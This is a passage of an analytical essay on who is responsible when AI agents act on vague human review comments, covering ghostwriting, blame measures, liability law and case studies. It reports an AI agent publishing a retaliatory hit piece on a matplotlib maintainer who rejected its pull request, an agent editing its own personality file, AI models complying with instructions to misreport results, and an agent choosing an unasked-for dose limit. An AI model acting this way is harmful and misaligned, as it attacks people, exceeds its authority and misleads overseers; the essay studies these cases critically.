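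The signer may also be unable to answer questions. DesignWrite's writers answered peer reviewers on the authors' behalf, and an agent can do the same in seconds. Suppose a pharmacy asks Carla why the warning in the dose case starts at 150 mg. She could ask the agent for a justification and pass it on, and the pharmacy might never learn that she had no reason of her own. An agent also makes ghostwriting much cheaper. Wyeth paid at least $20,000 for a review article, so only a well-funded company could order dozens of them.

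But the doctors had to contend with a writer whose client wanted a particular message. Leiblum had to withhold her name to get her changes made. An agent will usually make the changes its user asks for, so a person who signs its work without controlling it has less of an excuse. An agent also has no product of its own to sell, although someone else's interests can still influence the draft. If a drug company offered doctors a free writing agent, for example, it could put its marketing messages in the developer's instructions, which the doctors might never see. That would be much like Wyeth's arrangement.

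The evidence would also be different. Lawyers could question Heydens about emails that were almost 18 years old, though he said he did not remember some of them. Questioning an agent under oath would mean little, so investigators would depend on its session log, if anyone had kept it.

### When a person steers and an agent signs

The reverse arrangement hides the person behind the agent. A company like Monsanto could ask an agent to review the safety of its product, have an employee comment on each draft until the conclusions suit the company, and then publish the review under the agent's name as an impartial reading of the evidence.

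If Monsanto's staff wrote the review, the employee would be a ghost author in much the same sense. Monsanto wanted outside names for their credibility. According to an email that lawyers read to Heydens, one planned paper would be "more powerful if authored by non-Monsanto scientists". Some readers might trust an AI's name for a similar reason, since software has no salary or shares. Gøtzsche, in *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?*, calls ghostwriting scientific misconduct and says part of the problem is that good names give papers credibility. The imaginary review would also gain credibility from the name on it, and it would be harder to challenge. Van den Berg could at least write to Williams. An editor could question the agent, but it may be unable to explain why the employee wanted the changes.

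An AI's name on a paper need not conceal anything, however. Readers of Claude's invariant subspace paper can see that Anthropic was behind it.

Ben, in the dose case, is not much like Heydens. His colleagues can read his comment, and he had nothing to gain from a higher threshold. Heydens also insisted on seeing the final manuscript, while Ben left one remark and may never have looked at the result. If the commit that changed the threshold doesn't mention him, he is more like any statisticians in the Danish trials who were left off the byline by custom rather than to deceive. Readers still lose information, and may think that the agent revisited the threshold unprompted, just as readers of a trial report may think that the doctors analysed the data.

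### Was the wrong the help, the secrecy or the interest?

Each answer implies a different rule for agents. If it was wrong for someone else to write the text, agents should not draft anything that a person will sign. That rule seems far too broad, because it would condemn Schwartz's paper along with Wyeth's. *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* (2011) treats a professional writer as less of a problem when the researchers keep control of their data and the final analysis. In that case, the remedy is to state what the writer did.

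The conflict of interest is a more serious candidate, because both companies wanted papers that would help them sell a product. This suggests that anyone who steers an agent should declare what they stand to gain, or in some cases leave the steering to others. But having an interest isn't always wrong. A law firm partner who comments on a draft contract is supposed to favour the client, and everyone involved knows it. Borgert argues that academic toxicologists have interests too, since reporting harm helps them win grants and publish papers. If he is right, readers need to know more about the people behind a paper.

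Suppose the glyphosate review had been identical except that it listed Heydens and his colleagues as authors. Regulators would have known that the assessment was partly Monsanto's own and could have allowed for that. An editor with a question would have known whom to ask. Monsanto would have lost the appearance of independence, which was a large part of the paper's value to the company. Most of the wrong would disappear, so concealment looks like the main fault, and the conflict of interest made it so harmful.

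A disclosure rule has to cover who controlled the text as well as who paid for it. Wyeth's supplement disclosed a grant but still misled readers about who had shaped the text. For an agent's work, an adequate statement would include who set the task, whose comments changed the substance and whom those people worked for, not just thanks for their "scientific support".

Fully disclosing who did what would not remove the guest author's own fault. McHenry (2010), in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, describes academic authorship as "an assertion of intellectual responsibility". Suppose a Wyeth paper had stated that DesignWrite wrote it, Wyeth edited it and the doctor signed it without changing a word. The paper would have deceived nobody, but the doctor's signature would have been worthless.

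The dose case has only this problem. Nobody hid anything or stood to gain, and the error still got through. A disclosure rule would have helped the pharmacy trace the 150 mg figure afterwards, but to prevent the error, Carla or someone else would have had to check the number against a medical source before approving it.

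## Who is to blame when a steered output does harm?

Carla could have looked up the dose before approving the 150 mg threshold, but she didn't. Whether she deserves blame depends partly on how closely she could read the change, which the example doesn't specify. Similar questions arise about Ben, Ana and the organisations behind them.

### Control and knowledge

Theories of blame usually require that a person helped to cause the harm, had some control over what happened, and knew, or could have found out, what might follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that control matters because it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident she could not have avoided by acting differently. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies similar conditions to people in large organisations, holding them responsible for an outcome if they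 helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

Ben had complete control over his comment but very little over what followed. He could have kept quiet or added that the threshold should stay where it was, but the agent chose the remedy. If Ben had seen the agent answer similar complaints by raising a limit, he could have foreseen that it might do so again. But if he thought he was writing to Ana, he had no reason to expect his complaint to change the code, and it is hard to see what he did wrong.

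Carla had no part in choosing the new threshold, but she could have stopped it. The pull request showed her the old and new values, so she could see that the threshold had gone up. She may not have known that 130 mg was a harmful dose. That is a poor excuse if checking was part of her job, because she could have looked it up in a medical reference in a few minutes. Her excuse is much better if checking wasn't part of her job, or if her employer had given her sixty changes to approve that day. That workload wouldn't have forced her to approve the change, but it would have reduced the control she really had.

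Ana controlled the task and could have told the agent never to change a dose limit without a medical source. She had reason to if she knew that agents tend to fill in missing details themselves. She shares the operator's role with her employer. She started the agent, but before Ben typed anything, the employer had decided who could steer it and whether a pharmacist must approve changes to dose limits. The employer therefore had more control than Ana, Ben or Carla over which kinds of error could reach a patient, but less over this particular one.

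The AI company can't plead ignorance of the risk, because it almost certainly knows that errors like this will happen, even though it can't identify them in advance. Suppose, using invented figures, that one comment in 10,000 leads its agent to make a harmful change, and that the agent acts on a million comments a month. The company should then expect about a hundred harmful changes a month. Whether it is to blame depends on what it did about the risk, for example whether it trained the model to ask before changing a dose and warned its customers that the model might not ask.

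### When everyone has an excuse

Ben only complained, Ana never mentioned 150 mg, and Carla didn't write the code, so each of them can blame somebody else. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) described it in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible.

People usually blame whoever is in charge or the whole group. Thompson argues that both distort the idea of responsibility. If Ana's manager took the blame for everything her department did, everyone would know whom to call, but the manager might have done nothing wrong. If "the team" took the blame, Ben and Carla would be blamed equally, though one wrote a reasonable complaint and the other approved a dangerous number. Thompson prefers to ask what each person contributed and whether they did so willingly, and then to examine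 their excuses one by one.

Carla might argue that somebody else would have approved the change if she hadn't. This excuse is weak because it would clear every member of a large enough group. Ben's excuse that he didn't know an agent would read his comment is strong if it is true.

People blamed "the computer" for mistakes long before computers could draft anything, and many programmers treat bugs as a fact of nature. "The agent did it" is a new form of this excuse, and it is more believable because the agent really did pick 150 mg. But blame is not a fixed quantity, so the agent's part, however large, doesn't reduce Carla's blame for approving that number with the same amount of checking.

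In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns from data, the people who make and use it may be unable to predict or control what it does, so there can be harms for which nobody meets the conditions for blame. He called this a responsibility gap. It differs from the problem of many hands, in which several people are partly responsible and it's hard to tell how much. The 150 mg threshold might be an example of a responsibility gap, since nobody on the project chose it and perhaps nobody foresaw it.

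Philosophers who deny that such gaps exist often reply that people can be to blame for using a machine they know they can't predict. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though they couldn't have known which child it would bite. An employer that lets an agent change dose limits without an expert check takes a similar risk. The reply is less convincing if the agent had done the same kind of work for years without a serious mistake, because the employer then had some reason to rely on it.

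The approval step provides a better reply in the dose case. Matthias's argument is strongest for machines whose actions take effect at once, such as a car that swerves, whereas a pull request doesn't take effect until it is approved. The agent's choice may have been unpredictable, but Carla could see it before she approved it and only had to check the number. Approval closes most of the gap when the approver has enough time and knowledge, but not when it is delegated to agents, as Manji's was, which leaves the whole gap open.

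Sometimes nobody deserves blame for a harm. If Carla had checked the threshold against a respected medical reference that turned out to be wrong, the patient would still have received a harmful dose. Carla would have done her job, but someone would still have to answer to the pharmacy. Part of the worry about responsibility gaps may be a worry that nobody will answer for a machine's mistakes. An employer can solve that problem by naming someone in advance. Being named doesn't make that person guilty, though it can make them look guilty.

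### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how people are blamed for accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had limited control over, which protects the system rather than the person.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so operators estimated it from a tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* reported on its front page that the accident was "Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Yet the plant's managers had ignored repeated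 trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. A presidential commission described problems throughout the system, but its report still contrasted good equipment with "human failures".

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the public focused on them when other people had determined what they could see and do. She makes a similar argument about the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Her most recent case is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. When Elish wrote, the person facing possible criminal charges was the safety driver, whose job was to watch the car drive and take over in an emergency. Approving an agent's pull requests all day can be a similar job, with long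 stretches in which nothing goes wrong.

Carla could easily become a moral crumple zone, because she is the human named on the approval. But unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments misled them, Carla could see the correct number in the pull request. Blaming her would be fair if she had two changes to read that day and a pharmacist nearby to ask. If she had sixty changes and nobody to ask, her employer had turned her approval into a formality and should take more of the blame than she does.

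Ben could become a crumple zone too, although he had even less control over the result than Carla did. A programmer who traces the 150 mg figure will find the agent's commit and, just before it, Ben's complaint. People could easily conclude from this that Ben had asked for the change, particularly if they would rather not criticise the agent, its vendor or the company's own settings.

Elish's idea is a good warning against blaming the nearest human without looking further. But it doesn't tell us how much blame that person deserves, and without some way to judge that, it is hard to tell a scapegoat from someone who was careless.

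### Putting numbers on responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, offers a way to measure both responsibility and blame. It starts from the usual test of causation, under which a person caused an outcome only if acting differently would have changed it. This test gives odd results when more people act than necessary. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, changing any single vote would not change the result, so the test implies that nobody's vote caused the victory.

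Chockler and Halpern therefore ask how many other things would have had to change before one person's action made a difference:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that person. Someone whose action is not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch would change the winner, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, a switch by any one of the six winning voters would change the winner, so k is 0 and each of the six scores 1.

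In the dose case, the outcome to explain is that the program gave no warning at 130 mg. Suppose the program would have used the 100 mg threshold without Ben's comment, and the agent would have restored that threshold if Carla had rejected the new one. Then Ben's comment, the agent's choice and Carla's approval each score 1, because changing any one of them would have prevented the harm. Ana's task scores 0, because without it there would have been no warning at any dose.

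Now suppose a second reviewer, Dan, also approved the change, and the project needed only one approval. If Carla had refused, the change would still have gone in. Her decision matters only if Dan refuses, so k is 1 and she scores 1/2, as does Dan. If the project required both approvals, either reviewer could have stopped the change, so each would score 1.

| | Ben's comment | The agent's choice | Carla's approval | Dan's approval |
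|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla is the only approver | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Both approve, one approval is enough | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both approve, the project needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores in a row add up to more than 1 by design, unlike the shares of influence that Kim and colleagues' tool calculates, where one participant's share shrinks as another's grows. The table also suggests that adding optional reviewers to a project reduces each reviewer's responsibility, while requiring every approval leaves each reviewer fully responsible. The measure does not show which arrangement catches more errors.

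The scores also depend on what would have happened otherwise. If Carla's refusal had left the program with no warning, the 130 mg prescription would have passed anyway, and her approval would score 0.

### From responsibility to blame

The degree of responsibility depends on how things really were, whatever anyone knew at the time. For blame, Chockler and Halpern use what the person believed before acting. They take each situation that the person thought possible, work out the person's degree of responsibility in it, and average the results according to how likely the person thought each situation was:

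degree of blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

Suppose Ben thought there was a 10 per cent chance that his comment would lead the agent to raise the threshold. His degree of responsibility for the higher threshold would be 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, so his degree of blame is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

That is Ben's blame for the higher threshold. His blame for the missed warning could be lower still, because he may have expected Carla to catch a dangerous number. If he thought she had an 80 per cent chance of catching it, he saw only a 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 chance that his comment would put a dangerous number into the program. Carla may have relied on Ben in the same way. If she assumed he knew about drugs and saw a 2 per cent chance that the new threshold was dangerous, her degree of blame is also 0.02.

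Both figures are tiny, although Ben's comment and Carla's approval each score 1 for responsibility. This is an example of the problem of many hands. Under this formula, the more people trust one another to catch mistakes, the less any of them is to blame, even if nobody is checking.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman who fires the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, ten reviewers might leave equally careless complaints on ten projects, and an agent might turn only one into a dangerous change. The reviewer who wrote that complaint would have caused more harm than the other nine without being more careless.

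### What the formula cannot decide

In another of their examples, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor had never heard of this side effect, so his degree of blame is 0 if the calculation uses what he believed. But the side effect was well documented, and a simple test would have revealed the patient's blood pressure. If the calculation instead uses what he should have known, his degree of blame is high. The formula works with either set of beliefs and doesn't determine which to use.

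Carla's degree of blame is 0.02 given what she believed, but close to 1 if a proper check would have shown her that the program would miss harmful doses. Nearly all of that difference depends on whether she had a duty to check. A third option is to judge people by what they believe after the harm, when the danger seems obvious. Anyone who judges Carla later will have to resist doing this, because they will know about the 130 mg prescription.

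Duties also determine which failures to act belong in the calculation. Suppose a pharmacist in the next building would have spotted the mistake if she had read the pull request. Her failure to read it then scores 1, the same as Carla's approval, because her warning would have worked. Nobody would blame her, because reading other people's pull requests was not her job, but the formula doesn't take duties into account.

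Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that they leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, which moral judgments need. Their example is President Truman, who was clearly among those responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Deciding whether he acted wrongly also requires considering what else he could have done and what would have followed. In the dose case, a saboteur who posted Ben's exact words hoping for a dangerous change, and who also put the chance at 10 per cent, would have the same degree of blame as Ben under their definition. Ben's main alternative, silence, was also risky because it would have left pharmacists with a warning they might learn to ignore.

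Despite those limits, the measure captures something about how people judge each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. A version of Chockler and Halpern's measure was a better predictor of how people assigned responsibility to group members than either a simple test of whether one member had made the difference or a model based on how far off each member's count was.

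Observers might therefore hold Carla less responsible if Dan had also approved the change. But the players in the game all had the same task, and none of them supervised a machine. The headlines about Three Mile Island suggest that when a machine is involved, people may concentrate blame on the human closest to it, even if others could also have prevented the accident. These headlines are weaker evidence than an experiment because they reflect what officials and the plant's management had told journalists.

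### Do vague instructions make cheating easier?

Ben had nothing to gain from a higher threshold. Vague feedback is more worrying when the reviewer would benefit from an output they would rather not ask for. For example, a sales manager could comment "These results need to look stronger" on an agent's report and leave the agent to work out how.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes experiments that tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. In the first, 597 people saw the results of ten die rolls in private and reported them. They earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote an exact rule for each possible roll.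 Some trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always a six. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95 per cent of the people who reported their own rolls were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who wrote rules, 50 per cent of those who chose training examples, and 15 per cent of those who used the dial. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were nearly the same.

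Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people like to think of themselves as honest, and someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to spell out a lie. But people who used these vaguer methods probably knew what they would get. When a separate group looked at the sets of training examples, their most common predictions of how the machine would behave were correct. Vagueness would therefore be no defence under Chockler and Halpern's formula, because blame depends on what a person expects, not on how she phrases the request.

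The third experiment is closer to a code review, because 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, both for a human and for an AI agent. They described about 25 per cent of their instructions as asking for some cheating, though human raters put the figure at 40 per cent. The 25 per cent figure is about the same as for people who wrote exact rules, and both are far below the figure for the dial. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

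Review comments are also typed, so this result is fairly reassuring about commenters. The most alarming figures came from a dial and from training examples, which resemble an operator's settings more than review comments. For instance, an employer who told an agent to get as many of its pull requests merged as possible would be doing something similar to turning the dial.

However, these instructions came before any work existed, and honest reporting was easy to describe. When the sales manager reviews a draft and asks for stronger results, she rejects an honest version without asking for a dishonest one, and she can repeat her comment until the agent produces something she likes. The experiments did not test this. Repeated comments might give her even more cover than the dial, since each one would look like an ordinary request for improvement.

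How the agent responds to the hint also matters. Köbis and colleagues recruited another 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them to comply. In the die-roll task and a second task about taxes, people followed only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully. The AI models followed about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating more than a general reminder about fairness did.

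A human assistant may refuse a shady hint, and if he goes along with it he shares the blame. With a compliant agent, the manager loses that check on her behaviour, so she has more reason to state what the agent must not do, for example that it may rewrite the summary but not leave out any results. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. A public pull request helps because her colleagues can read the comment, but they can't read what she hoped it would achieve.

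### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, a routine code review led an AI agent to publish a piece that nobody admits to having asked for. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had opened a pull request offering a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), it was responding to an issue labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, reviewed the pull request and closed it. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new contributions, and that he had prepared this task for beginners to learn from.

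The agent then researched him, wrote a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping", and linked to it from the pull request. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the attack to 11 February.

Shambaugh and a volunteer analysed the agent's activity on GitHub and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, publishing the post eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was running by itself at the time. But it doesn't rule out that somebody had told the agent beforehand to retaliate against people who rejected its work.

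The operator later came forward anonymously, in a statement that Shambaugh quotes in a further post, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). They described the agent as a social experiment. They had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. (One line states that the operator "did tell it what to say". This is probably a slip for "did not", since the lines before and after it are denials.)

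The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be "an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are one person's estimates of what happened, and the 20 per cent doesn't measure how much the operator is to blame. The operator's blame depends on what they expected, which Shambaugh, unlike the operator, doesn't know.

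Shambaugh's rejection of the code helped cause the attack. If he had merged it, the agent would presumably not have written the post, so his rejection has a degree of responsibility of 1. But he is not to blame, because he didn't instruct the agent to write the post and had no reason to expect an attack. Even if he had expected one, he would have been entitled to apply his project's rules, and the formula doesn't account for that right. For the same reasons, a reviewer who makes a fair criticism is not to blame for everything an agent does in response.

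If the statement is true, the operator did not instruct the agent to attack Shambaugh either. But they had given it a public blog, told it to answer critics without asking, and chosen to read its posts only after publication. They may not have foreseen this post, but they could have foreseen that an agent with those instructions might embarrass or insult somebody. That is enough to blame them for carelessness, and they are to blame for something worse if they ordered the attack.

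Their conduct afterwards is harder to excuse, because by then the agent had told them about the criticism. They replied only that the agent "should act more professional", and they left it running for six days after the post without explaining why.

The agent's account posted a comment defending its operator, arguing that a boss can discipline or dismiss an employee, but an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh warns that the comment seems confused. The argument is also a bad one, because the operator could have required their own approval before anything went onto the blog, or switched the agent off.

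Blaming an AI company is harder. The operator used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. One company's model may have written the post, but the operator has not said which.

Shambaugh thinks that whether a human ordered the attack matters less than many people assume, because personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That is a good reason to worry about future targets. But whether a human ordered this attack still matters for judging the operator, since a careless person and a malicious one deserve different treatment.

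About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. This is a rough count by the person under attack, but it suggests that people who read the agent's version first may blame the reviewer, rather than the agent or its operator, for a dispute in which he only followed the rules.

The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the case that included quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, and the site retracted the article. Shambaugh sees this as an example of the system working, because readers knew whom to be unhappy with. The agent's operator has also offered an explanation, but anonymously, so nobody can question them about it or easily check whether it is true.

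## What does the law say?

Few laws, if any, mention review comments on an AI agent's work. Any legal consequences of Ben's comment come from general rules about acting for other people, careless conduct and defective products, and from a few newer AI laws. These mostly apply to organisations, so Ben and Carla are unlikely to pay damages for the missed warning themselves, although Carla could lose her job over it.

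### If the agent were a person

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal, such as an estate agent who sells a house for its owner. US courts often follow a summary of this law, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), though it does not bind them. Under the Restatement, an agent has "actual authority" to do something if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said and done, that the principal wants her to do it. Neither the principal's private wishes nor the literal wording of the instructions settles whether she has that authority.

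Authority also covers whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's aims, as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, gives the example of a mechanic asked to repair brakes. He doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket, but the request doesn't authorize him to open a laboratory for new braking technology.

Suppose Ana's employer had hired a human freelancer, Max, and told him to deal with reviewers' comments. Ben writes, "This warning fires too often." Max could reasonably think he was allowed to show the warning once per prescription instead of on every screen. It is much less clear that he could reasonably think he was allowed to choose a new dose limit without a medical source. His belief that he had permission would be more reasonable if the company had accepted similar changes from him before, because the company's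 conduct counts as well as its words.

Max's principal is the employer, though, not Ben. Ben's comments matter only because the employer told Max to act on them. If a stranger had left the same comment, Max would have had no authority to change anything in response.

Even if Max exceeded his authority, the employer could adopt his change afterwards. This is ratification, "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", and it has the same effect as if the employer had authorised Max from the start. If the employer had put Carla in charge of accepting changes, her approval could ratify the 150 mg threshold. Ratification generally binds only a principal who knew the important facts, and Carla may not have known that 130 mg was harmful. But a court could decide that someone who saw a dose limit rise by half and didn't ask why had accepted the risk of being wrong.

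All this is only an analogy when an AI agent takes Max's place. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The Restatement requires both sides to consent to the relationship, and the agent takes on duties of loyalty that a court can enforce. A program can neither consent nor take on such duties. Ratification has a similar limit. In a case about an unauthorised advertising text message, described in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, a federal appeals court held that a company cannot ratify the act of someone who was not its agent and did not claim to be.

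The difference probably works against the employer. The employer could argue that Max had exceeded his authority, at least if he had signed a contract it didn't want. When software makes the change, a court has no second person's authority to examine, so it is more likely to treat the change as something the employer did with a tool.

### Who would the patient sue?

A patient harmed by the 130 mg dose could sue Ben for negligence. She would generally have to show that he owed her a duty of care, that he breached it and that the breach caused her injury. Ben's comment helped cause her injury, but making a fair complaint about a warning is not careless, so her claim would probably fail. She would have a better claim against Carla if checking doses was part of Carla's job.

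In practice she would more likely sue their employer. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work. The employee usually remains liable too, but the employer has more money and probably has insurance, and some laws protect the employee from having to repay the employer. California's Labor Code, for instance, generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs. Someone who deliberately used a review comment to cause harm for personal reasons could lose this protection.

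Carla's employer can still warn or dismiss her, within the limits of her contract and employment law. If she is a pharmacist, her professional body can also investigate her. A volunteer who reviews code for an open-source project has no employer to pay on his behalf or to dismiss him.

Vicarious liability requires that an employee was careless, and an AI agent is not an employee. If Ana, Ben and Carla all took reasonable care, the patient would have to show that the company itself was careless, for example because it let an agent change dose limits without a pharmacist's approval.

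In California, the company cannot defend itself by claiming that the agent acted alone. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) removed that defence, and the law firm Baker Botts notes that the change took effect on 1 January 2026. The rule, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, including the AI company as developer and the employer as user. Ana and Carla might also count as users if the patient sued them personally. Ben arguably used the agent if he named it in his comment, but probably not if he thought he was writing to Ana.

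The statute removes a defense but creates no new duty, so the patient still has to prove the rest of her case. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to PolicyRisk's *California AB 316*, they can also present evidence about the fault of other people or companies. The employer could therefore argue that the AI company should have trained its model to ask before changing a dose, and the AI company could reply that Carla should have checked the number.

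The foreseeability exception may also partly restore the old defense that the agent acted autonomously. A company can't make that argument, but it can apparently argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Courts will have to decide how different the two arguments are.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

In the European Union, the patient may soon not need to show that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, expressly including software, that are put on the market after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, as with the dose warning, a court must also consider "any failure of the product to fulfil that purpose".

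The directive places the duty to compensate on businesses in the supply chain, above all the manufacturer. In the dose case, the manufacturer is the company that sells the pharmacy program, presumably Ana's employer. The directive gives the patient no claim against Ben or Carla as employees. Their excuses don't affect her claim against the company, because she doesn't have to prove that Ben's comment was vague or that Carla was too busy. The company owes her the same amount even if a pharmacist should also have noticed the dose.

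If the 150 mg threshold came in an update under the company's control, the company also can't avoid liability by arguing that the program was safe when it first went on sale. It can't exclude its liability to the patient by contract either.

The AI company's liability is less clear. If its model ran inside the pharmacy program and made the program defective, the model would be a component and the company would be liable alongside the program's seller. But a coding agent only helps write the program and doesn't ship with it. The patient could argue that the agent was a defective product, but she would have to trace her injury back through Carla's approval to that defect. AI companies that sell agents to the public face a more direct risk. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it isn't at fault, but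 not for money the agent loses.

Ben's comment could still matter as evidence. Once the patient has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant material, which might include the pull request and the agent's session log. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the program was defective unless the company proves otherwise. This gives companies a reason to keep good records, though the duty to disclose covers only evidence they still have. The directive does not specify what happens if the software has already deleted the evidence, as it did with some of Manji's logs.

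Some reviewers are also manufacturers. Alex Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant who builds software with Claude Code, plans to start testing an app with outside users in mid-December. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) argues that the new liability rules matter more than the EU's AI Act for small businesses that build software. A self-employed developer may operate the agent, comment on its output, approve it and sell the product, with no employer to pay if something goes wrong. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, which should cover many volunteer projects.

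A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs and twelve others had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's article. In a country that misses the deadline, the patient generally can't use the directive directly against a private company and would have to rely on older national law, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product.

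The EU also considered a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to bring claims based on carelessness, but it withdrew the proposal. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive it, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Who must supervise the agent?

Product liability provides compensation after an injury. The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent some injuries by requiring human oversight, but only of "high-risk" AI systems. The company that provides such a system must build in the means to oversee it, and the organisation that uses it, called the deployer, must choose the people who oversee it. The Austrian regulator RTR describes this division in *Deployer obligations*.

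Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The text of the AI Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya also requires the provider to enable them to understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. So if an employer gave one reviewer sixty high-risk decisions to approve in a day, with nobody to ask for help, the employer would probably be in breach, not the reviewer.

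These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act's oversight duties may not cover the dose case. Writing code is not on the list of high-risk uses, and a program that compares a dose with a fixed number probably isn't an AI system, even if an AI agent wrote it. An agent could therefore choose a dangerous threshold without the duties applying to either the agent or the finished program. They would apply to an agent that ranks job applicants. If a recruiter commented "Too many weak candidates" and the agent began rejecting more people, the employer would need to have put a competent person in charge of overseeing it. The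 employer would also have to keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. By comparison, Claude Code keeps its session logs for roughly 30 days.

One duty already applies to Ana's employer if it operates in the EU. Since July 2026, all organisations that provide or professionally use AI systems have had to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". This is weaker than the earlier duty to ensure that staff were sufficiently literate. Training on how an agent treats review comments would be an obvious way to meet the current duty.

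### When a signature decides who answers

Lawyers in US federal courts have a much stricter personal duty. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each filing. By presenting it to the court, she certifies that she has made reasonable inquiries and that her legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it.

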